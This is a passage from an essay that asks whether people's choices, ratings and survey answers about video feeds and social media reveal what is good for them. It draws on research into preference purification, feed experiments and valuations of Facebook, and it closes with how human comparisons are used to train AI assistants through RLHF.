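If she watches with autoplay on, the probability that watching is better for her rises from 50% to 90/(90 + 70) = 56%. If she watches with autoplay off, it rises to 60/(60 + 10) = 86%. If she stops with autoplay on, it falls to 10/(10 + 30) = 25%, because she stopped even though autoplay makes watching more likely.

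Her behaviour would be no evidence only if the two chances in a given row were equal. A strong frame brings them closer but rarely makes them equal. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore sound for behaviour that depends heavily on the frame, but it does not follow that behaviour is never evidence of welfare.

The calculation assumes that one of the two outcomes is better for Ana, whatever the autoplay setting. If her welfare consists in getting what she prefers, this assumption holds only if she has a preference that the setting did not produce. Many economists believe that people have such preferences and that an analyst can recover them.

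### Removing the mistakes

Preference purification means reconstructing the preferences a person would have if she made no errors of reasoning, and using those to judge her welfare. The best-known example comes from *Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whichever food is at the front of the counter. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. They treat a choice as a mistake if the customer would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control.

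Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a mathematical method for doctors who must decide for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey, but they are inconsistent. She fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the loss aversion and the distorted weighting of probabilities, and bases her decision on what remains.

In a hypothetical case, a treatment has an even chance of adding three healthy years to a patient's life or taking away two. If the patient gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, the treatment's value to him is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −0.75, so he would refuse it. Without loss aversion, its value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the doctor goes ahead.

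It is hard to say what error the doctor has corrected, since the patient may have understood the odds and hated the thought of losing two years. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make a similar objection about probabilities. Someone who has just read that a risk is 1%, and gives it extra weight, holds no false belief to correct. They accept that a doctor may need to reconcile a patient's inconsistent answers before she can use them, and object only if she claims to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. A video service could likewise reconcile a user's contradictory clicks so that its software can handle them, without having discovered her true ranking.

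### The inner rational agent

Infante and his co-authors test purification with two imaginary men. Joe is an ordinary man who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If Joe's choices are mistakes, SuperReasoner should choose the same food however the counter is arranged.

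SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and perfect logic may not determine the weights. If it does not, he can follow his inclination towards whichever food is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. So he may choose as Joe does, and removing Joe's errors will not reveal which food Joe really prefers.

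Economists who purify preferences therefore seem to picture a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and an outer layer of faulty psychology that distorts the agent's wishes. Infante and his co-authors say psychology gives no support for such an agent. Attention can fully explain Joe's choices, because he gives more weight to the food he notices more. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

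Psychologists have no reason to expect system 2, the reflective decision-maker in models of self-control, to contain a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own, even if one identifies it with the inner agent. If slow reasoning evolved as a later addition to quick, automatic thinking, it may work mainly as a helper. Sunstein has replied that it is "psychologically fine" to think that people have preferences before they choose and then fail to satisfy them. Sugden, whom Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, answers that it is not psychologically fine.

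The critique does not apply to many ordinary corrections. When energy companies sell identical electricity under different tariffs, customers often pick one that costs them more. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an analyst can safely call this a mistake. Preference purification becomes problematic when the person understands the options and has to weigh different kinds of goods, as users do when they choose between learning something and being amused.

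### Preferences as fallible evidence

Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who named preference purification, does not think that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people sometimes care about things other than their own interests, and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of false beliefs. Preferences can still be evidence of welfare, much as a patient's account of her symptoms is evidence of her illness.

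Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out the conditions for trusting preferences as evidence of well-being. The person must have true beliefs about the alternatives, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and choose with her own well-being in mind. Hausman thinks we can often tell whether these conditions hold from platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. On this view, economists can use preferences without first settling what well-being is.

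A service can use the conditions to grade different kinds of engagement. Ana can judge a single clip better than a year of clips, and she knows little about the rest of the catalogue. If she opens a report about a war, she may be acting from duty rather than for her own benefit. Hausman also defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant. Paying for a language course after comparing several may meet that definition, but letting the next clip play hardly does. A service that accepts his view should therefore give the purchase much more weight than the clip, even if watching the clip took longer.

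Hersch objects that the same platitudes can support other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys or health statistics. If preferences favour one policy and a survey favours another, Hausman's account gives no reason to rely on the preferences instead of the survey. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks that Hausman and McPherson need to do more to show that preferences are good evidence.

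These objections count against giving preferences automatic priority. They are weaker against the claim that preferences are one kind of evidence about well-being among several. That claim is enough for a platform to learn something from behaviour, but the platform would also have to collect the other kinds of evidence, and could not conclude from engagement alone that users are better off.

### What a person endorses on reflection

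Hausman also replied to the charge that purification requires an inner rational agent. He describes someone who cares about her health and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. He argues that facts about this ordinary person, which she can confirm herself, let us conclude that she would really rather have fruit.

In "On the Econ within", Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine Joe looking at his waistline in the bathroom mirror after eating cake in the cafeteria. He is no longer hungry, and he regrets the cake. But if he had been unable to afford the cake when he was hungry, he might have regretted the fruit. Joe values health, small pleasures, self-discipline and spontaneity, and the weight he gives each depends on where he is and what he is thinking about. Asking him which setting brings out his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on the setting.

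The statistician Leonard Savage once worked through a similar conflict in his own preferences among four gambles, which he later laid out as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

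Savage at first preferred A to B, and D to C. The table shows why this troubled him. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so he thought they should not affect either decision. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. He asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000, and decided he would not. He therefore changed his second preference from D to C, and felt that he had corrected an error.

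Savage made his preferences consistent through reflection, but he did so by relying on his reaction to yet another description of the choice. As *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out, nothing guarantees that this method gives the uniquely correct answer. Someone else could have become consistent by keeping D and giving up A instead.

Reflection is still useful evidence when a person reaches the same conclusion in many settings. If Joe regretted the cake at the mirror, at lunch and on holiday, his regret would be hard to dismiss as a product of the mirror. For a platform, the answer to one pop-up question after a late-night session is therefore weak evidence, but a wish that a user repeats on different days and in answer to different questions deserves a good deal of trust.

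### Coherence and ranges

The philosopher Lukas Beck has proposed a way to choose between a person's conflicting preferences. He compares each preference with her other attitudes, such as her plans, beliefs and regrets. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another and otherwise as close as possible to what they are now. This method doesn't assume that an inner rational agent has already formed these preferences.

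*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) illustrates this approach with the example of Simon, who always takes cake at work. When he is training for a marathon, he regrets the cake and prefers fruit. The preference for fruit fits better with his regret and his wish to run well, so an analyst should use it to judge his welfare.

Simon could also become consistent by giving up the marathon. To decide between such options, Beck would use common knowledge about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. Anyone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare can do this, because there can be other evidence too. The move isn't available if welfare consists in satisfying one's informed preferences, as *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* holds, because facts about health then matter only through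 what the person would prefer if she knew them.

The 2026 article raises a more serious difficulty. In 2007, Ljubljana announced plans to close its centre to cars. Many residents protested, but most approved once the change was in place. They may have learned that their fears were mistaken, but living in a quieter city may also have changed what they valued, including how much they cared about getting to work quickly. If so, the plan altered the attitudes an analyst would use to test their old and new preferences. Moving a cake along a counter is unlikely to do that, but a feed that someone uses every day for years could.

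For such cases, the article proposes treating a preference as a range. Consider an energy-saving appliance that is equally likely to gain its buyer €1,500 or cost her €1,000. In one context she counts losses double, so the appliance is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250 to her. In another she counts gains and losses equally, and it is worth €250. If neither context involves a misunderstanding, her preference is the whole range from −€250 to €250. An analyst may use other evidence, such as a trial of how the appliance affects people's lives, to choose a value within the range. The limits prevent the analyst from imposing something she would not choose in any context.

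A range that includes both harm and benefit also gives a service a reason to hold back. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that when the benefit is in doubt, a recommender should either make no suggestion or choose one that is less likely to leave the user worse off. The paper is mainly about suggestions for places to go, where a bad suggestion means a wasted journey.

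Ranges give users less protection from a platform when that platform designs the frames. The more frames it tries, the more likely it is to find one in which a user chooses what the platform wants, and that choice then falls within her range. To keep such choices out of the range, an analyst would need a reason to exclude frames that the platform selected for their effect on sales or viewing time, including frames that mislead nobody.

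### Valuing opportunity

Sugden proposes that economists stop looking for the preference behind the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* cites his opportunity criterion, which values people's freedom to choose even when their choices are inconsistent. In the criterion's simplest form, a person has more opportunity when she keeps all her existing options and gains another. Sugden imagines economists advising citizens rather than advising a benevolent planner who wants to know what is good for them. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

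For a video service, the criterion favours a large catalogue, a search box, a chronological feed alongside the ranked one, and an easy way to turn off autoplay. It can also favour letting users set their own time limits. Although a limit removes options later in the day, being able to set one in the morning is an extra option, and people in the phone experiment were willing to pay for it.

The opportunity criterion is harder to apply to the order of a feed. If every video stays in the catalogue, the service can put any of them at the top without reducing anyone's formal opportunity. But it can shrink a user's practical opportunities by leaving unfamiliar videos off the screen, even while the catalogue grows. To apply the criterion seriously, an auditor would have to count what people can find with reasonable effort, which again requires a judgment about how much attention is enough.

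Opportunity is also not a measure of well-being, and Sugden does not offer it as one. A company that gives users more options could fairly say that it respects their freedom, but it could not conclude from this that their lives are going better.

### An unexpected hobby

Suppose Ana has never thought about clocks. Her feed starts showing her clock-repair videos because similar viewers watch them for a long time. Three years later, she spends her Saturdays restoring old clocks, has made friends at a repair club, and would be sorry to lose any of it. She says this whenever she thinks about it, not only when she has just finished a good video.

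The sceptic's argument does not discredit her preference for repairing clocks. The feed caused it, but she would now keep repairing them whatever the feed showed. She also meets Hausman's conditions fairly well, since she knows what the hobby is like and pursues it for her own sake. Her commitment is good evidence that the hobby benefits her.

Ana's endorsement of her clock hobby is much weaker evidence that the feed made her better off than she would otherwise have been. A different feed might have led her to join a choir, and three years later she would have endorsed singing just as sincerely. She can compare her life with clocks to her life before them, but not to the life she would have had in the choir. Coherence with the rest of her life cannot settle the comparison, because her friendships, plans and weekends would have formed around whichever hobby she had. Asking what the earlier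 Ana would have chosen with full information may not settle it either, because she might have known every fact about clocks and choirs and still had no reason to prefer one.

Brown's account of authenticity explains why the hobby can be Ana's own despite its origin. Brown says that authenticity involves both acting on desires that one wants to have and understanding oneself. He imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. The question helped to construct her desire, but the desire is just as authentic. A feed can do the same by showing people things that make them reconsider who they are.

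But the colleague's reasons were easy to see, and the reasons for a feed's suggestions usually are not. If the service told Ana that it suggested clocks because she finished long videos about careful manual work, she would learn something about herself. If it gave no reason, she might decide that she had always liked clocks, when the service had only been testing what would keep her watching. Brown therefore argues that recommender systems need to be explainable and that users need to be able to control them. Brown also thinks that current systems often frustrate the desires people want to have, because the systems rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

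In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) tests whether an activity expresses a person's values or only serves some other purpose by asking whether she would be glad to have a clone do it for her. Ana would happily let a clone fill in her tax return, but she would want to repair the clocks herself, which suggests that repairing them expresses her values. Edelman would have recommender systems give more weight to choices that express values, but has no proven way to interview millions of users about them.

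Suppose instead that the feed had led Ana to an extreme diet. She has friends among the other dieters, endorses the diet on reflection and would not let a clone follow it for her, but she is becoming ill. Reflective endorsement, coherence and Edelman's test give much the same result for the diet as for the clocks, and so does the opportunity criterion if she is free to stop. The clearest difference between the two cases is her health. An analyst can take it into account by treating preferences as evidence of well-being alongside other evidence, as Hausman proposes. His view is therefore the most useful of the replies for judging feeds that change what people want, although it does not settle how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

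### Theories that do not need a true preference

Someone who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure, or of goods such as health and knowledge, can accept that Ana has no preference independent of the feed. A hedonist would compare how much she enjoys life with the clocks to how much she would have enjoyed it with the choir. A defender of objective goods would compare her friendships, skill and health in each case. Both can say that one feed was better for her even if she would have endorsed either.

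An analyst who uses objective goods has to decide which goods to count and how to weigh them against each other. Hersch mentions measures such as life expectancy, literacy and access to urban green space, and more specialised ones for patients with spinal fractures or children bullied at school. A video service can't use any of these to work out how many hours of learning make up for an hour of lost sleep. It could ask users to set the weights, but their answers may depend on how it asks, or it could set them itself and impose its own idea of a good life. The service also sees very little of what matters, since its records show that Ana watched a video about clocks but not that she made a friend at the club.

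Pleasure is difficult to measure for other reasons. Since viewing time does not capture it, researchers mostly rely on what people report. In one method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strongly they felt various emotions during each. In another, they say how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Infante and his co-authors note that these judgments, like choices, can depend on context, because people give extra weight to whatever part of their lives they are thinking about. Ana may report being happier if the service has just asked about her clocks than if it has just asked about her sleep.

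## Asking users instead of watching them

A user's answer may be a better guide than a click, even if the answer depends on context. The video service could ask Ana which videos she would like more of, how her evening went, or what she would pay to keep the service, instead of inferring what she wants from her viewing. Researchers have tried all of these questions, and the answers often differ from what they would infer from engagement.

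### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 American Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. A browser extension hid and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts from both sets in random order. For each post, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, which emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If it was political, they also said how partisan it was and whether its author was hostile to the other side.

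| Outcome | Algorithm's posts compared with the latest posts (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |

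Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer than the chronological feed did, so it was clearly better by that measure. But it was only slightly better overall at showing users what they said they wanted, and it was worse for politics. These differences are modest and don't support the stronger claim that people dislike what the algorithm shows them.

The order of the questions may have influenced the result for political posts. The paper lists the question about wanting similar posts last, after those about anger and hostility. If participants answered in that order, they had just considered how hostile a post was when they decided whether they wanted more like it. This could not produce a difference between the two sets of posts by itself, because participants answered the same questions about both, but it could have led them to give hostility more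 weight than they would in ordinary scrolling.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed would look like if it followed users' answers. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 posts a score of 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones the algorithm chose. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and fewer posts came from people on that side.

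A reader may therefore be offered a calmer feed that is also closer to her existing views. The researchers suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly a considered preference, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it. They found a partial remedy in the way ties are broken. Posts can receive only three possible scores, so many tie, and the original method ordered tied posts at random. Putting the less hostile ones first greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. However, the designers chose this rule themselves and did not base it on anything users said.

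The range of posts was also narrow, because the algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might welcome civil posts from political opponents if a feed included more of them.

### Feeds that young adults built

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people more control over the result. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had engaged with low-quality news but had given it no more than one coin.

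Each of them chose one of three invented people, such as an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative, and built a news feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. They measured similarity using rank-biased overlap, which is higher when two rankings share more items, especially near the top.

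The participants' feeds overlapped less with the engagement ranking than random feeds did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. A random feed puts some popular posts near the top by chance. Participants ranked popular posts that high less often because they wanted accuracy and a balance of views, and the posts with the most reactions tended to lack both.

This striking result comes from a small and unusual group. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people whose coins and reactions agreed, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. They asked participants to build a feed for someone else so that nobody would feel pressure to make their own tastes look respectable. But people may prescribe more fact-checking for an imaginary student than they would read themselves. This may also explain why the participants' feeds, unlike the preferred posts in the Twitter study, contained about as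 wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two had approached the task as if they were a company trying to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, so their choices were a poor guide to what they wanted. The researchers had also attached labels such as "Your friend liked" to four randomly chosen posts, and some participants said they ranked posts higher because of the labels.

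### Questions about life as a whole

A service might ask users how satisfied they are with their lives instead of asking about particular posts. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that these answers can depend on the previous question. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz reported asking students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. When the question about life came first, the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the question about dating came first, the correlation was 0.66.

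Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai found a similar pattern in 1991 with questions about marriage. The correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question did. But in that second order it fell to 0.18 when the researchers told people beforehand that they would ask one question about marriage and one about life in general. People then seem to have taken the general question to be about the rest of their lives, since they had already described their marriages. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means that the same question measured different things depending on how it was introduced.

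Effects this large are unusual. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined many of these experiments in 2005 and found that the order of the questions made only a small difference on average. Question order can still matter in large surveys. The polling company Gallup asks Americans to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the economist Angus Deaton found that people randomly chosen to answer questions about politics first placed themselves about 0.6 points lower.

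A service that gives the same survey to users of two feeds avoids part of the problem, because anything that lowers everyone's answers equally will not affect the comparison. But an earlier question can change which feed scores higher. Suppose one feed helps people sleep and the other teaches them more. Asking about sleep just before life satisfaction will tend to favour the first feed, and asking about learning instead would favour the second.

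### Putting a price on a free service

Economists often prefer prices to ratings, because naming a price makes people compare a service with other things they could have. For *Valuing Facebook* (2019), Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, asked a national sample of Americans to value social media platforms. He randomly assigned each person one of two questions: the most they would pay each month to use a platform, or the least they would accept each month to stop using it. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports answers from current users.

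| Platform | Median willingness to pay | Median willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 | $99 |
| YouTube | $5 | $88 |
| LinkedIn | $8 | $99 |
| WhatsApp | $10 | $100 |

For objects such as mugs, people often demand about twice as much to give one up as others would pay to get one. For Facebook, the ratio here was about 20 to 1. Standard theory can explain a small gap, because paying leaves a person slightly poorer than being paid, but it can hardly explain one this large.

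Sunstein suggests that some people regard social media as a waste of time, so they use it but would not pay for it. Others may be protesting a charge for something that has always been free. In a pilot survey of 439 Facebook users, 46% of those asked what they would pay gave an answer of zero. A question about paying, unlike one about being paid, may also remind people of what else they could buy. *Valuing Facebook* adds that demanding a large payment to give up Facebook may be another kind of protest, and may greatly overstate how much the service improves people's lives.

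Other figures in the survey are also reasons for doubt. Non-users of Facebook were willing to pay a median of $5 a month for it, the same as users, although the users' average was higher. For eight of the nine platforms, the median compensation people demanded was $99 or $100. People use LinkedIn and Snapchat for very different things, so many respondents may have just picked a round number.

Estimates of what free services contribute to society depend heavily on which question people are asked. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated Facebook's contribution from what people would need to be paid to give it up. Marginal Revolution's *Valuing free goods* quotes their results, which put the reservation price for the 2017 version of Facebook at $2,152 in 2003 dollars and its contribution to welfare in the United States at an average of $16 billion a year between 2003 and 2017. According to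 the post, this shows fairly strong demand, but not whether Facebook is good for people on balance. Multiplying Sunstein's medians by the number of Facebook users would give a total about 20 times larger from one question than from the other.

### After a month without Facebook

People might give better valuations of a service once they know what life without it is like. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested this in an experiment published in 2020. According to Sunstein, they asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want for leaving the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen half of the 61% who asked for less than $102 to leave.

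Those who left Facebook became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed. The improvement was small, 25% to 40% of the usual benefit of therapy. They also knew less about politics. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app less than before. Yet when the researchers asked how much they would want to be paid to stay off for another month, the median answer was about $86.

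Sunstein compares this with the original $100 and calls it a modest fall. But the $100 is the median for everyone recruited, and the people paid to leave had all asked for less than $102. Their own median beforehand was at most $100 and probably lower, so the month away may have changed it by less than $14.

It seems odd that people would demand $86 to spend another month off Facebook when the first had made their lives better. Sunstein suggests that they may have anchored on their earlier figure, failed to notice a small improvement, or not connected it with leaving Facebook. He also suggests that they may care about things that questions about mood leave out, such as keeping up with politics and friends, and think these worth some extra anxiety. The $86 is a poor measure of what people want if they were anchoring, but if they were making a considered trade, it may be a better measure of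 their preferences than their happiness is.

The answer also depends on what other people are doing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, and the average was $59. But students would pay an average of $28 to have all the participating students at their university leave for a month. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

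The students' answers can be consistent, even though they look like a preference reversal, because the students were comparing different things. If a month in which nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to a student with the average answers, a month in which she and everyone else use it is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 to avoid it. Being the only one to leave is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87. She will therefore keep using TikTok every day while wishing that nobody did. Neither a change of layout nor a survey about only her own account would reveal that wish.

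### Interviews that help people decide

Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that survey designers should work like architects and help people build a sound preference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar. Participants wrote a description of a feed they would like. A chatbot then interviewed them in three stages, about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what the posts should be like. They also marked how important each answer was. A language model used the results to pick posts from a collection of Bluesky posts.

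Participants rated 20 posts from the feed based on their own description and 20 from the feed based on the interview, without knowing for certain which was which. The researchers ran an initial study with 102 people, improved the system, and then ran a second study with 400. About half of the participants in each study had the interview.

| Result | Initial study: interview | Initial study: own description | Main study: interview | Main study: own description |
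|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts approved | 67% | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| Posts disapproved | 13% | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| Preferred this feed overall | 40% | 38% | 48% | 29% |

In the initial study, participants also compared pairs of posts. The ranking based on the interview agreed with their choices 61% of the time, compared with 48% for the ranking based on their own description, which is no better than chance.

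Some of this gain could have come from describing the feed a second time. To check, Popowski and colleagues asked the other participants to write a second description, with written advice to think about the same points the chatbot raised. In the main study this produced no reliable improvement, so the exchange with the chatbot itself seems to have helped.

The interview sometimes collected facts that people had left out. One participant wanted news about "my community" and, when the chatbot asked where that was, said northeast Ohio, which they plainly knew beforehand. In other cases the interview added wishes that mattered little. A participant in the initial study had asked for positive posts that would help them learn and discover new places. The interview turned this into a long description of a feed about fashion, and the participant preferred the original feed because it was more positive.

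### The interviewer is also a frame

When a chatbot asks whether posts should be "light/playful only" or "full-on spicy", it offers two options that the user may never have thought about. Popowski and colleagues report that participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, and sometimes copied and pasted them. The researchers accept that people construct many of their preferences during the interview, and that the suggestions help shape those preferences.

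This makes the approval figures harder to interpret. People would approve of more posts if the feed satisfied a taste the interview had uncovered, but also if it satisfied one the interview had created. There is some evidence that the interviews changed people's standards. Interviewed participants rated even the posts from their original descriptions lower than the other participants rated theirs. A service that looked only at average ratings might conclude that interviews make users less satisfied.

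A better test would use two chatbots that make different suggestions. One might give humorous posts as examples and the other expert analysis, with users assigned at random. If the two groups got similar feeds, the interviews would probably be finding preferences that people already had. If each group got a different feed and liked its own best, the chatbots would have helped to create the preferences. Asking again a month later, without any suggestions, would show whether those preferences had lasted. Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction only in a single session.

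Interviews can still be useful despite this objection, because a preference that someone has formed by comparing examples, and can revise, is easier to defend than one produced by whatever was at the top of a page. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people say they are unsure. Those precautions matter more if a company runs the interview, because it could test suggestions for their effect on revenue, as it tests layouts.

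### Most users do not answer

People usually open an app to watch or read something, and few will stop to improve what it shows them next month. Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or controls such as a "Do not recommend" button. Some of the young adults in Kim and colleagues' study complained that such controls are hidden in settings. Others doubted that people care enough about their feeds to use the controls, or that they want the same thing from one day to the next.

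A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but it can mislead if they differ. Suppose that 60% of a service's 100,000 users like a new feed and the rest dislike it. If 1% of those who like it answer a survey, and 3% of those who dislike it do, there will be 600 favourable answers and 1,200 unfavourable ones, which wrongly suggests that only a third of users like the feed.

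Predicting the missing answers, as YouTube does for its star ratings, does not remove this problem, because the predictions are based on answers from people who chose to respond. A better approach is to pay a random sample of users to answer, including people who would normally ignore the survey. A service could then learn how well a feed works on average, but it would still know little about what each user outside the sample wants.

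### Comparing the methods

Researchers can combine watching users and asking them with experiments that take a service or feature away from randomly chosen users. Each method measures something different and has its own weaknesses.

| Method | What it measures | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What people do with the options in front of them | Order, defaults, autoplay, displayed ratings and impulse |
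| Immediate ratings | How people judge an item or feel at the time | Ratings they have just seen, the scale, their mood and who answers |
| Later reflection | What people think of their use, or their lives, when they look back | Question order, suggested answers, memory and the wish to seem sensible |
| Randomised withdrawal | The average effect of losing a service or feature | How long it lasts, what people do instead, whether friends leave too, and the wording of any survey |

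Asking people how they feel in the moment relies less on memory than asking them later, but it does not show what caused the feeling. *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, published in 2013, used experience sampling, in which people report how they feel several times as they go about their lives. People who had used Facebook more felt worse by the next report, while those who had talked to others directly felt better. Loneliness predicted more Facebook use but feeling bad did not, which counts against the explanation that people used Facebook because they felt bad. Something the researchers did not measure could still have caused both the use and the decline.

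Random assignment deals with that problem, so experiments in which people give up a service provide the best evidence about how it affects them. But these experiments often measure the outcome with another survey, and participants know they have left the service. The Facebook experiment also covered only people willing to leave for less than $102, so it provides little evidence about those who valued the site most. And it measured the effect of leaving while most other people stayed. The students' answers about TikTok suggest that the effect of everyone leaving would be quite different.

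Agreement between methods is most informative when the same frame could not have affected all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that a feed is good for Ana, and that each of three methods gives the right answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three favour the feed, the probability that it is good for her rises to

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

If the methods always make the same errors, three favourable results provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 70%. Clicks and ratings from a page that displays predicted ratings come close to this, because the prediction can raise both. A choice made under several layouts, a rating given without a prediction and an answer given weeks later share fewer sources of error. If all three favoured lectures over highlights, the order of a list would be unlikely to explain the result.

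All of them could still reflect a taste that months of lectures have given Ana. Taking the lectures away might make her feel worse for a while, as a smoker does in the first week without cigarettes. A trial that began with new users, before they had formed habits, and followed them for a year or more would give a better comparison of the lives that two feeds lead to.

When methods disagree, averaging their results would hide the most useful information. The people who left Facebook felt better, learned less about politics and still wanted to be paid to stay away. A hedonist would give most weight to how they felt. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would count the lost political knowledge against leaving. On the preference-satisfaction theory, the $86 they asked for matters most, provided it was more than a slight adjustment of the figure they had started with.

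## Ratings and feedback given to AI assistants

The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also ask paid raters and ordinary users which replies they like, and use the answers to train the assistants. If the rating task itself affects those answers, it also affects how the assistants later reply to people who never took part.

### How comparisons train an assistant

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a request and two replies and picks the better reply. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score. They assume that the scores determine how likely people are to prefer reply A to reply B:

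P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the assistant so that it writes replies with higher scores.

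The formula allows for annotators sometimes picking the lower-scoring reply by mistake. But it gives each reply a single score for a given request, so it assumes invariance. The order of the replies on the screen and the wording of the instructions must not favour any reply, and annotators must rank replies the same way whether they compare them or rate them one at a time (procedure invariance).

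The reward model also cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. To match this, A would have to score 2 points above C and also 1 point below it. The model's best fit is to give all three the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split for each pair.

The scores have no zero point, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the probability that people pick one reply over another. A high score therefore means that people would pick the reply over the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the reply benefited them.

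### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers, who have put much effort into combining annotators' choices, should first check whether those choices are preferences at all. In one existing dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

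The researchers classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report, and another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers chose the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the figures do not show how common such inconsistency is.

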